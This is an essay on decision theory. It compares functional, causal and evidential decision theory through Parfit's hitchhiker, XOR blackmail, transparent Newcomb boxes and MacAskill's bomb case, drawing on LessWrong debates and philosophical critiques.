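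Vladimir Nesov, who has long argued for updateless choice on LessWrong, prefers to reason about impossible situations directly. In the discussion of *A Short Note on UDT*, he suggests setting up the desert and the town separately, so that we can describe a traveller who is in town but remembers that the driver expected him not to pay and refused to take him. This history could not happen, but we can still find the traveller in the description and consider what he would do. Nesov thinks that replacing situations with observations makes the problem easier to describe but harder to reason about in unfamiliar cases.

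Leong answers that a traveller who always refuses could work out that such a situation is impossible. To keep reasoning within it, he would need a paraconsistent logic, one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. There may be several such logics, and many agents can't use any of them, whereas every agent has inputs. This seems right as an account of what the driver forecasts, because she has to deal with whatever traveller she finds, and few travellers know how to reason from contradictions.

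The driver can calculate that a refuser's procedure returns "refuse" on input 2 without using a logical counterfactual. But to compare his options, a traveller whose procedure actually returns "pay" on that input must suppose that it returns "refuse". Knowing what the driver is predicting doesn't tell the traveller how to make that supposition.

### When a mistake in an impossible situation is costly

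Leong's remark that a situation must be possible if you are in it sounds like common sense. Nesov denies that an agent can always rely on it. Suppose the driver makes her forecast by simulating the traveller in town. The simulated traveller sees a street and a cash machine, remembers the ride, and reasons as follows:

1. I am in town, so the driver has already rescued me.
2. Nothing I do now can change that.
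3. I will therefore keep my $100.

The traveller in the driver's forecast cannot tell from what he sees that the town exists only in that forecast. He starts by wrongly assuming that he has already been rescued, and so decides not to pay. The driver reads off this decision and leaves the real traveller, who would have reasoned in the same way, to die in the desert.

Nesov's argument applies only if the agent cannot tell from its observations that the situation is impossible, and something that matters depends on its response. If no one predicts the response or otherwise acts on it, a mistake in an impossible situation does no harm. The argument therefore gives reason to worry only about situations that a predictor might consider, not about every situation one could describe.

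A traveller who knows that his own procedure never pays, and that the driver predicts perfectly, can deduce that he isn't really in town, though, as Leong notes, he might be wrong about the driver or about himself. An agent that is still deciding usually can't make this deduction, because it doesn't yet know what its procedure will return, and under some theories it should set such knowledge aside while it decides. Whether an agent should also doubt what it plainly sees is harder to settle, and the right choice in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem depends on the answer.

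In the hitchhiker problem, refusing in the imagined town hurts the traveller. In other cases, an agent gains by responding in a way that makes a situation impossible. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited correspondence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, discusses one called XOR blackmail. ("Xor" is the logician's word for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if exactly one of these statements holds:

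- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. If his predictions are perfect, her policy determines when it arrives:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

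EDT recommends paying once she has the letter, because paying would then show that she has no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. The table supports refusing, because her policy doesn't change the chance of termites, and if she has none, the policy of paying costs her $1,000.

If she would refuse, she never receives the letter in a house without termites. Nate Soares, who argues for FDT in the correspondence, explains that the predictor must still consider that situation to find out what she would do. When he sees that she would refuse, he cannot send the letter to a house without termites, since its claim would then be false. Soares sums this up as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Her refusal in a situation that never occurs saves her $1,000.

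She also can't tell from the letter alone whether she is in the impossible situation, because the wording is the same with or without termites. If she refuses when she has termites, the same rule makes her refuse in the situation that the predictor only imagines. This is a clear case of Nesov's point, and it doesn't require an input that never arrives, since the same letter does reach her when she has termites.

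Soares's correspondent objects that problems with perfect predictors are often self-contradictory, and that an agent who gets the letter would do best to pay, since her paying would imply that her house has no termites. Soares replies that the problem works just as well with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. He adds that a deterministic agent faces contradictory branches in every decision, and that this is how a decision procedure works. We write a program to return its highest-rated option so that returning a worse one would be a contradiction.

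This makes contradictions seem less alarming, but it doesn't explain how the driver or the blackmailer should reason from one. Both still need to know how the agent would respond, and the procedure's output on an input provides that.

### A function that nobody calls

If a predictor runs a simulation, the agent's procedure does receive the input, but only inside the simulation. In the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Nesov makes a stronger claim while arguing with Said Achmiz, another LessWrong contributor. Nesov holds that the procedure can have a definite response to an input even if nobody ever runs it on that input, even in a simulation.

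His example is a function *f* that takes any text and always returns 0 or 1, depending only on the text. Even if nobody ever runs *f* on the text "green sky", *f*("green sky") still has a value, either 0 or 1. We might even prove that it equals the value of another function on another input without working out either value.

Achmiz answers that a function nobody calls returns nothing. If the sky never turns green, he never responds to a green sky, so his response is neither 0 nor 1. He allows that we can ask what his response *would* be, but whoever answers must assume that the sky has turned green. He also agrees that it makes sense to ask what *f* would return, but he rejects the question of what it *actually* returns when it never runs.

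Nesov is right about the response as a value, and Achmiz is right about it as an event. The sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336 even if nobody ever adds the two numbers, but no calculator displays 7336 if nobody presses the keys. Since "response" can mean either the value or the event, each can think the other is denying something obvious.

Nesov and Achmiz also use "impossible" differently. Nesov applies it to whatever does not happen given the agent's actual policy, and even to things that happen only with very low probability. He would call it impossible to make a billion dollars on the stock market by following a random number generator. Achmiz objects, correctly, that in ordinary usage this is possible but very unlikely. He adds that anything really happening to him must be possible. But the hitchhiker's mistake doesn't depend on the word, since we could also describe it as reasoning badly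 in a town he will never see.

The important question for decision theory is whether an uncomputed value can affect anything. Nesov claims that real processes can be sensitive to such a value, and Achmiz asks him to elaborate. The driver's decision could be such a process. Suppose that she reads the traveller's code without simulating him, finds a line that makes him refuse to pay if he is in town, and drives away without him. Nobody has run that line, in town or in a simulation, but she would have taken him if it had made him pay, so his life depended on the value of a function on an input that it never received.

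Achmiz could accept this and reply that the driver was responding to the code, which is an actual object in the desert. That is true, and no influence travels back from the unvisited town. But the code matters to her only because it determines what the procedure returns in the town, which is the fact about the traveller she needs evidence for. If two programs had very different code but returned the same act on that input, she would treat them alike.

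Another commenter in the same thread gives the example of a program that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma by copying its opponent's last move. Someone shows it a record of 100 rounds in which it defected every time and its opponent cooperated every time. The program could not have played like that, but it still cooperates, because its opponent's last move was to cooperate. Achmiz replies that the program is in a real situation, in which someone has given it a false record. The same applies to the simulated traveller, who really is in a simulation. This usefully corrects the idea that an agent could be present in an impossible place, but it does not affect the driver's method, because she only needs the program's response to the record, whether the record is true or false.

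### Travellers who are not programs

Nesov suspects that the disagreement comes from comparing a person to an algorithm, and Achmiz's doubts have the most force there. The function *f* has a value for "green sky" because Nesov stipulated that it has one for every text, but no one has stipulated this about people. A person's response to a green sky might depend on how he had slept, who was with him, or a chance event in his brain. Perhaps nothing about him today determines what he would do, in which case there is no value for a predictor to find.

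We could try to include all these influences by giving the function a complete description of the person and his surroundings, and perhaps having it return a probability for each act. That might give even a human traveller a definite value, but the driver would have to specify the exact town, day and state of mind. If small differences in these details changed the answer, "what he would do in town" would have no single answer, even though each fully described case did.

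The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different doubt in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. But if the sign means "positive" there, the same physical machine does exactly what ours does and only the notation is different.

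*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the two calculators run different algorithms that depend on the same function, and that how people read the sign makes no difference to the machines. This reply works only if we can identify the function each machine computes, which MacAskill denies. His objection is a problem for FDT, under which the traveller should pay because the driver's model of him computes the same function as he does. It is less of a problem for the driver, who wants to know whether he will hand over $100. Whether he does so doesn't depend on which algorithm we attribute to him.

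There can be facts about what people would do even if people aren't programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers typically describe a disposition, such as fragility or solubility, by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. In the same way, a traveller can be disposed to pay his debts even if he never owes anything. So a human driver has something to predict, though she would have to judge it from his face and history instead of his code.

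A sugar lump could have got wet, however, but a refuser could not have reached town with a driver who is never wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can have a disposition to respond to impossible conditions. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan think so, and Vetter argues against them in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*. The driver doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a refuser could still seem to be in town if he woke up on a film set of it with a false memory of the ride. If he is disposed to keep his money when everything looks like that, she can leave him in the desert because of that disposition, which even Vetter could allow because its conditions are possible.

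## Transparent boxes: what seeing the money proves

In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see the situation that is in doubt, unlike the traveller in the desert, who cannot see the town he may never reach. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the $1,000 in one and whether the other holds $1,000,000 or nothing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Should he leave the $1,000 behind?

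The most common view is that the agent should take the extra $1,000. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives the obvious reason that he would otherwise forgo money he could have. CDT and EDT agree here, although they disagree when one box is opaque. Taking both boxes gets him $1,001,000, taking one gets him $1,000,000, and nothing he does can change what is in them. His choice isn't evidence about the contents either, because he can already see them.

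FDT tells him to take one box. Under FDT, an agent who sees the money does not set the probability of a full box to 1 and keep it there while he compares his options. What he sees only tells him which output of his decision function he is choosing, namely its output on the input "full" and not its output on the input "empty". With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, and an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, the sums are:

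- One box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The second line is strange because when the agent considers taking both boxes, he imagines that he would probably be looking at an empty box, although he is looking at a full one.

EDT's answer depends on the predictor being fallible. If she is never wrong and the agent knows it, he assigns probability zero to taking both boxes when the large one is full. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT to exclude acts with probability zero, so one-boxing is the only option left.

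They defend one-boxing by pointing out that the problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. In both cases, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to people who she predicts will then give up $1,000. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because the $1,000 is more vivid in one and death in the desert in the other, and because cheating the driver feels like a betrayal. The similarity is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't show whether to give up the $1,000 in both or keep it in both. Someone who feels sure that taking both boxes is right could equally well conclude that the traveller should keep his money.

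Yudkowsky and Soares's other arguments concern what an agent would want beforehand. If they knew about the problem in advance, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to take one box. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecast what he would do while wearing it, he would take one box and expect $990,000, whereas he expects $11,000 if he can see the money. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice would lead him to pay to avoid true and relevant information.

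### Four policies and two rules

The rule that Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor includes the words "on seeing both boxes full". Kocurek states the problem more briefly and keeps the rule from the ordinary version, in which the predictor puts the million in a box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The two rules are equivalent when the box is opaque, because the agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor has done. The wording matters when the box is transparent, because the agent's choice can then depend on what she put in it, which gives him four possible policies.

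Call it the full-box rule if she fills the box when the agent *would* take one box on seeing it full, and the actual-choice rule if she fills it when he *will in fact* take one box. With a perfect predictor, the policies lead to these results:

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Full-box rule | Actual-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full; he gets $1,000,000 | Full; he gets $1,000,000 |
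| One box | Both boxes | Full; he gets $1,000,000 | Full or empty; he gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Empty; he gets $0 | No consistent prediction |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty; he gets $1,000 | Empty; he gets $1,000 |

To fill in the last column, we suppose the box is full and check whether the agent then takes one box, as the rule requires. We then suppose it is empty and check whether he takes both. An agent who always takes one box passes only the first check, and an agent who always takes both passes only the second.

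An agent who takes both boxes when the large one is full and one box when it is empty fails both checks. Whether the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, his choice makes her prediction wrong. Dorst discusses a machine that behaves in the same way in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. It has a red light and a green light, receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, and turns on the other one. The machine is easy to build, but no one can give it a correct prediction of its behaviour unless it malfunctions. A transparent box likewise shows the agent what the predictor expects him to do.

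Dorst notes that the conflict disappears if nobody shows the machine the prediction. The ordinary Newcomb's problem avoids the difficulty for this reason, since its box is opaque. The full-box rule avoids it differently, because the predictor has to forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the box full. Similarly, someone can predict without paradox that the machine will turn on the green light if it receives the word "red".

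Making the predictor slightly fallible doesn't help here, although it did when the driver had to predict a refuser. Under the actual-choice rule, the contrary agent proves her wrong every time, so her accuracy about him is zero. She could have a good record overall only if she seldom met agents like him.

The agent who takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty causes the opposite problem, because either prediction about him would come true. The actual-choice rule requires the predictor to be right but doesn't specify how she reaches her prediction, so it doesn't determine which one she makes. If she first supposes that the box is full, finds that he would take one box, and stops there, he gets $1,000,000. If she first supposes that it is empty, finds that he would take both, and stops there, he gets $1,000.

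The best policy also differs between the two rules. Under the full-box rule, the agent's response to an empty box has no effect on the prediction, so he may as well take both boxes if he finds it empty. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, this is worth an extra $10 on average. Under the actual-choice rule with a perfect predictor, only the policy of always taking one box guarantees the million. An agent with this policy would leave the $1,000 behind and get nothing if he saw an empty box, but because he would do this, the predictor never leaves the box empty. If he would instead take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the predictor could leave it empty, and he would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

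The rest of this discussion uses the full-box rule, because it gives every policy exactly one result.

### Is the full box really there?

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the agent, looking at a full box, considers taking both. The following claims can't all be true:

- The box is full.
- The predictor is never wrong.
- The agent takes both boxes.

To imagine taking both boxes, the agent has to give up either the claim that the box is full or the claim that the predictor is accurate. Under CDT, he imagines that the box is still full and the predictor has made a mistake. Under FDT, he imagines that the predictor is still accurate and the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that both ways of imagining the untaken option contain something impossible, but they prefer FDT's because agents who use it get richer.

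A natural reason to side with CDT is that the agent can see the money but has only heard that the predictor is never wrong. If someone in ordinary life saw a million dollars in a box and took both boxes, it would be sensible to conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, not that the money was an illusion. The problem rules this out by stipulating that she never makes mistakes. An agent who accepts the stipulation but still wants both boxes infers from the sight of the money that the box is really full, and then that nothing he does can empty it. The traveller who sees the town and concludes that he has already been rescued reasons the same way. A perfect predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves the box empty, so the agent never reasons this way in front of a real million dollars. The scene with the full box occurs only in the thoughts of the predictor or of someone considering the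 problem.

Vladimir Nesov concludes that your choice determines whether the problem describes something that actually happens. It does if you take one box, but if you take both, the large box is empty in reality. On his view, seeing the full box is part of what a procedure does with a certain input, so it can't prove that the input came from a real box.

Said Achmiz, his opponent in the discussion of the hitchhiker, thinks an observer is entitled to take what he sees as given. In his view, whatever is happening to him is real, and he wouldn't be seeing it if it weren't happening. He says that if the sky turned green, he would act as though it had, rather than decide that the event was impossible.

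Achmiz is right that everyone who actually stands in front of a full box sees a million dollars and is correct to believe it is there. If the predictor is perfect, they also all take one box. For an observer who trusts both his eyes and the predictor, seeing the money therefore proves that he will take one box, even before he has decided to. It doesn't support taking both.

Nesov's point concerns agents who would take both boxes on seeing the money. If nobody runs their procedure on that input, their mistake never gives anyone a false belief, but it does leave them with an empty box. Whether seeing the money is a good reason to conclude that it is there therefore depends on whether we judge the inference by the beliefs it gives actual observers or by what happens to agents whose procedures contain it.

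### People who could have existed

Writers on updateless choice use the term "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", for a person who could have existed but doesn't, because no one ever runs the computation that would go through all of that person's thoughts. The philosopher's usual zombie is instead a body that behaves like a person but has no conscious experience. If someone did run the l-zombie's computation, it would claim to be conscious and therefore not an l-zombie.

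This idea leads to an argument about when an observer may rely on his own existence:

1. Suppose that nobody may infer from his experiences that he exists. Unless the universe is vast enough to contain every possible mind, far more minds are possible than actual. Each of us should then conclude that he is almost certainly an l-zombie, which is absurd.
2. So we should allow the inference. The same procedure would lead an l-zombie to a false conclusion, but nobody actually has his thoughts, and everyone who does draw the conclusion is right.
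3. This policy is usually harmless, because nothing in the world depends on what an l-zombie would decide.
4. It can be harmful when something does depend on it, for instance when a predictor acts on a forecast of his decision.

The argument therefore supports believing what we see but sometimes choosing as though we hadn't seen it. In the transparent problem, an agent who would take both boxes if he saw a full one is an l-zombie in that situation, unless the predictor has simulated him seeing it. He would infer that the money was real, and this inference costs the actual agent $999,000.

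An l-zombie never infers anything, so anyone wondering whether he is one can be sure that he isn't. Achmiz made a similar objection about functions that nobody calls. But this inference doesn't help an agent get the million, because if his procedure includes the thought "I am wondering, so I exist, so the money is real", the predictor can forecast the result of that thought too.

Another argument against relying on what one sees uses a case in which a person's choice affects whether he gets to make it. Suppose humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal probability, and a predictor has kept one man in suspended animation. She wakes him and offers him a button that does nothing except hurt him. She makes the offer only if humanity has flourished and she predicts that he will press it, or if humanity has died out and she predicts that he won't.

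A simple way to take account of the offer is to ask, for each policy, how good the world probably is given that he has received it. If he is someone who presses, the offer means that humanity has flourished. If he is someone who refuses, it means that humanity has died out. He therefore presses, as though he could save the species by hurting himself. Let the survival of humanity be worth L and the pain cost 1. Judged before the offer, the policies compare as follows:

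- Pressing: ½ × (L − 1) + ½ × 0 = ½L − ½.
- Refusing: ½ × L + ½ × 0 = ½L.

Refusing is better, because his policy affects only when he receives the offer and whether he gets hurt, not humanity's chances.

We could try to repair the simple method by giving a value of zero to every world in which he doesn't receive the offer, as if he didn't care about worlds where he isn't there to choose. Pressing then scores ½ × (L − 1) and refusing scores 0, so he still presses. The repair also makes his choices depend on where we set zero on the scale of value. Normally, adding the same amount to every outcome's value doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it could change whether an agent prefers to exist.

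This case has the same structure as XOR blackmail, and the same limitation when used as an argument about the boxes. It shows that an agent goes wrong if he treats his policy as evidence about things it doesn't influence. But a follower of CDT can take the offer into account and still refuse, since pressing the button does nothing for humanity. The error comes from how the simple method uses the evidence, so the case doesn't show that an observer should ignore what he sees.

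The transparent boxes are a harder case for CDT, because the agent's policy affects whether the box is full. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and those who take one get $1,000,000. But with a 99 percent accurate predictor, only 1 percent of two-boxers see a full box, compared with 99 percent of one-boxers. An agent who treats the full box as given compares only the two payoffs, while an agent who chooses a policy also considers how often each payoff is available.

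The 1 percent of two-boxers who find the box full are neither l-zombies nor mistaken about the money, and they leave with the largest prize. So if the predictor is fallible, the possibility that the scene is unreal can't justify FDT's recommendation to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend one-boxing even to an agent who knows the box is full, because a procedure that gives this answer does better on average. An agent can reject that reason without being wrong about what is in front of him.

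### Choosing inside a simulation

A defender of CDT may be able to get the million without giving up the principle that an agent should start from what he sees. Radford Neal's *When to take one box, when to take two* recommends taking both boxes from a moderately good predictor but makes an exception for one who is almost never wrong. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, such a predictor would have to foresee what people do even when their choice depends on whether they recall a certain memory or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that she could do this only by simulating each person's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are in.

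On a functionalist view of the mind, which holds that anything organised in the right way is conscious whatever it is made of, the simulation is conscious too. Its thoughts are just like those of the real chooser, so someone deciding about the boxes can't tell which of the two he is. If he is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. Let *s* be the chance that he is the simulation. In the ordinary problem with an opaque box, CDT compares:

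- The expected gain from taking one box: *s* × $1,000,000.
- The expected cost of taking one box: (1 − *s*) × $1,000.

With one real chooser and one simulated one, *s* is a half, so one-boxing has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected loss of $500. One-boxing is better as long as *s* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. The argument assumes that the simulated chooser wants the real one to get the money.

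Neal recognises that this may no longer count as Newcomb's problem, since the chooser can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. If the problem requires that certainty, he thinks a version with almost perfect predictions is impossible. If the simulation had no conscious experience, the chooser would know he was the real one. Neal would then treat the prediction like any other statistical forecast and take both boxes. Quantum physics also rules out copying a person's physical state exactly, so the simulation could at best be very good.

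The argument seems to work even better with transparent boxes. To follow the full-box rule, the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box. If an agent who sees a full box expects to take both boxes, he must be the simulation, because the real agent will find the large box empty. He loses nothing by taking one box, and doing so gets the real agent a million dollars. If he expects to take one box, he could be either the simulation or the real agent, since both see a full box, and taking one box is still better by the same calculation as before. An agent who sees an empty box knows that he is real, because the predictor never simulates an agent seeing an empty box, and so he takes both. CDT thus arrives at the best of the four policies under the full-box rule.

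This also answers Achmiz's question about what difference it would make if he were in a simulation, given that the whole universe might be one. It matters here because his choice would determine what goes into another box. He can keep his principle that whatever happens to him is real, since he would really be in a simulation, but he can't conclude that the predictor has already put a million dollars in the real box.

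### Predictors who do not run the agent

The simulation argument does not apply if the predictor makes her forecast without simulating anyone. Neal describes a town of Norwegian and Italian families in which she is right 80 percent of the time. She might use church membership lists, library records, or bowling scores. The townspeople have no reason to think they are simulations, and under CDT they should take both boxes, whether or not they can see into them. The same may well be true under FDT, since a forecast based only on bowling scores would not depend on the output of their decision procedures.

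The hard case is a predictor who reasons about the agent's procedure without running it. Neal claims that she would need a simulation. This is plausible for people who might change their minds at the last moment, and his version of the problem is about human beings. It is much less plausible for a short computer program, because the predictor could read the program's response to a full box from its code, as the driver did with the traveller's, without creating a second chooser.

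She can sometimes predict a program's output without tracing its steps, so the objection that working out what a program does is just another way of running it doesn't always apply. The objection is plausible when she traces every step of a long calculation on paper, because it would then be hard to say what running the program would add. But someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000 without having seen its code. Similarly, a person's published opinions about Newcomb's problem might be enough to predict what he would do with a full box. Neither forecast contains anything that a functionalist would have to count as the chooser's mind.

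A CDT program that knows the predictor works like this can be sure that the money in any full box it sees is real. It would therefore take both boxes if it saw a full box, so it finds the large box empty and gets $1,000. An FDT program finds the large box full, can be just as sure that the money is real, and leaves the $1,000.

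## The bomb: acting on a plan after the unlikely has happened

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 still gets a million dollars. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar case in which following FDT can kill the agent. A man must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago forecast his choice by simulating him. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast that he would take Right, and left it empty if she forecast Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Her note says that she forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left. The man is happy, and he is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from his choice or predict him again.

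CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

### Before the prediction and inside the room

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that it matters whether the simulated man sees a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulated man sees an empty box, the real man can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the real box is almost always empty, and if the predictor errs, he pays $100 and lives. FDT recommends this plan, so the two theories, FDT and CDT, recommend the same choice in front of a bomb. They differ only if the predictor forecasts what he would do on seeing the bomb and the note, much as under the full-box rule she forecasts what an agent would do on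 seeing the money.

On that reading, let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for him as burning to death. He takes Left for free whenever it is empty, so his plan only has to settle what he does if he sees a bomb. Before the prediction, the expected losses are:

- Planning to take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D.
- Planning to take Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, which is almost exactly $100.

Left is the better plan if D is less than about 10²⁶ dollars, or roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of a painful death, though pricing a life this way may seem cold. Someone who values his life above 10²⁶ dollars should plan to take Right, which is also the best plan under FDT.

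Inside the room, with the bomb in view, the losses are:

- Taking Left: D.
- Taking Right: $100.

The error rate no longer enters the calculation, and Right is better for anyone who would pay $100 to stay alive. Both calculations are correct. The first weighs the outcomes by their probabilities before the predictor acted, and the second gives the bomb a probability of 1 because he can see it. The dispute is about which one he should use to choose a box.

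MacAskill thinks it must be the second. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring him should choose the act with the highest payoff. Some Bayesians hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as his evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

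Several commenters object that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker breaks the same principle, since the traveller is already safe in town and knows it. In the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Said Achmiz would pay the driver but take Right. He argues that the traveller has received his life for a much smaller price, whereas the man with the bomb would get nothing for burning. This is a good reason to pay if the traveller cares about fairness or gratitude, but not if he cares only about his life and his money. In that case, Guaranteed Payoffs requires him to keep the $100. MacAskill accepts that he should keep it, though he thinks it is good to be the sort of person who pays.

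Another commenter suspects that FDT looks bad in the bomb case because people generally reason poorly about tiny chances of disaster. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning them to death, even with no predictor involved. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the predictor errs 1 percent of the time, planning to take Left costs $10 on average and planning to take Right costs $99. FDT then recommends Left even to someone who can see that Left will cost him $1,000 and Right would cost $100. This is easier to accept than burning to death, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on the example being horrific.

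### What "doing better" compares

Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by how much utility they achieve. MacAskill finds that the two measure this in several ways. Sometimes they compare what agents get over their lives, sometimes the average result of facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes an expected value calculated from an unspecified starting point. They also count what an agent would have got in possible worlds other than her own, but MacAskill doesn't find that test compelling.

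He thinks they are usually asking which decision procedure would be best for an agent to run. CDT and EDT are meant instead as standards for judging acts. Chess has a similar distinction between the rule that defines winning, checkmate, and the advice that helps people win, such as not bringing the queen out early. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow something else. And since no human brain could do the calculations any of these theories require at every moment, the best procedure for a person would probably be a collection of rough rules.

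*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that someone could invent a world to punish any given theory, so such worlds don't count against any of them. FDT is supposed to do best in "fair" problems, where only the agent's behaviour matters. MacAskill objects that FDT's supporters haven't defined this class of problems, and that causal theorists would in any case claim to do best in the standard problems by their own understanding of expected utility.

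Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, offers a more exact standard in his comments on the critique. He says a theory does well if its policy has the highest expected value according to the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill thinks this standard leads to absurd advice. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs, it seems she should still order avocado.

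Demski answers that a policy can give different responses to different discoveries. Even judged by her earlier beliefs, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like, so she orders hummus. Her response to liking hummus affects only what happens if she likes hummus, whereas the man's response to seeing a bomb also affects whether there is one. That is why he can choose differently when he judges by the earlier probabilities than when he judges by what he sees.

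Demski also argues that his standard doesn't just judge FDT by FDT's own criterion. If they could choose a procedure for later problems, agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose FDT, whereas agents who follow FDT would keep it. This is an advantage of FDT as a procedure to adopt in advance. It would settle what to do in the room only if an act is rational whenever it comes from the best procedure, which MacAskill denies.

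### Paying one dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects to FDT's verdicts. In his main example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. He asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

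A commenter replies that this depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that ruin would cost you $100,000, and that she threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction *q* of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs *q* × $100,000 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if she threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz agrees that the details matter, but some possible blackmailers are still reliable enough that FDT would recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar.

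He doubts that followers of FDT do better in any sense that should persuade a causal theorist. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. FDT's followers do better only if we also count the people the blackmailer left alone. In the bomb case, we can imagine a trillion trillion men with each plan. Of those who plan to take Left, about one burns to death and the rest lose nothing. Those who plan to take Right all survive, but nearly all of them pay $100, for a total of about 10²⁶ dollars. If D is below that total, Left does better when we compare the two whole groups, but Right does better when we compare only the men who see a bomb.

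Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. That test considers only what happens once the agent is in the room, so it favours CDT here. He admits that he cannot prove it is the better test, just as he cannot prove from neutral premises that one should pay the dollar. He also questions whether FDT needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood, but his objection to its verdicts doesn't depend on that.

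In another of his cases, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 2, and never existing 0. If *p* is the chance that his father's choice would have matched his own, having no children scores (1 − *p*) × 10 and having them scores 2. FDT therefore recommends that he make himself miserable whenever *p* is above 80 percent, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

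One commenter objects that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because a son whose father followed CDT can choose between a good life and a miserable one, while a son whose father followed FDT is really choosing between a miserable life and none. That is the second son's choice according to FDT, but Schwarz would say that never having existed isn't an option for him either. Another objection is that the father can't have faced exactly the same choice unless his own existence depended in the same way on *his* father's, and so on back through the generations. But the son needs only some evidence that the choices were alike, and the uncertainty in *p* allows for the possibility that they weren't.

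### A scene that almost never occurs

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that someone who would take Left almost never sees the bomb. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, the predictor foresees his choice, and he survives and keeps his $100. The paper quotes a comparison with people who boarded a plane that crashed. We would be wrong to call them fools for boarding, because we should judge their choice by what they knew at the time. Demski compares the man to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and complains when he loses.

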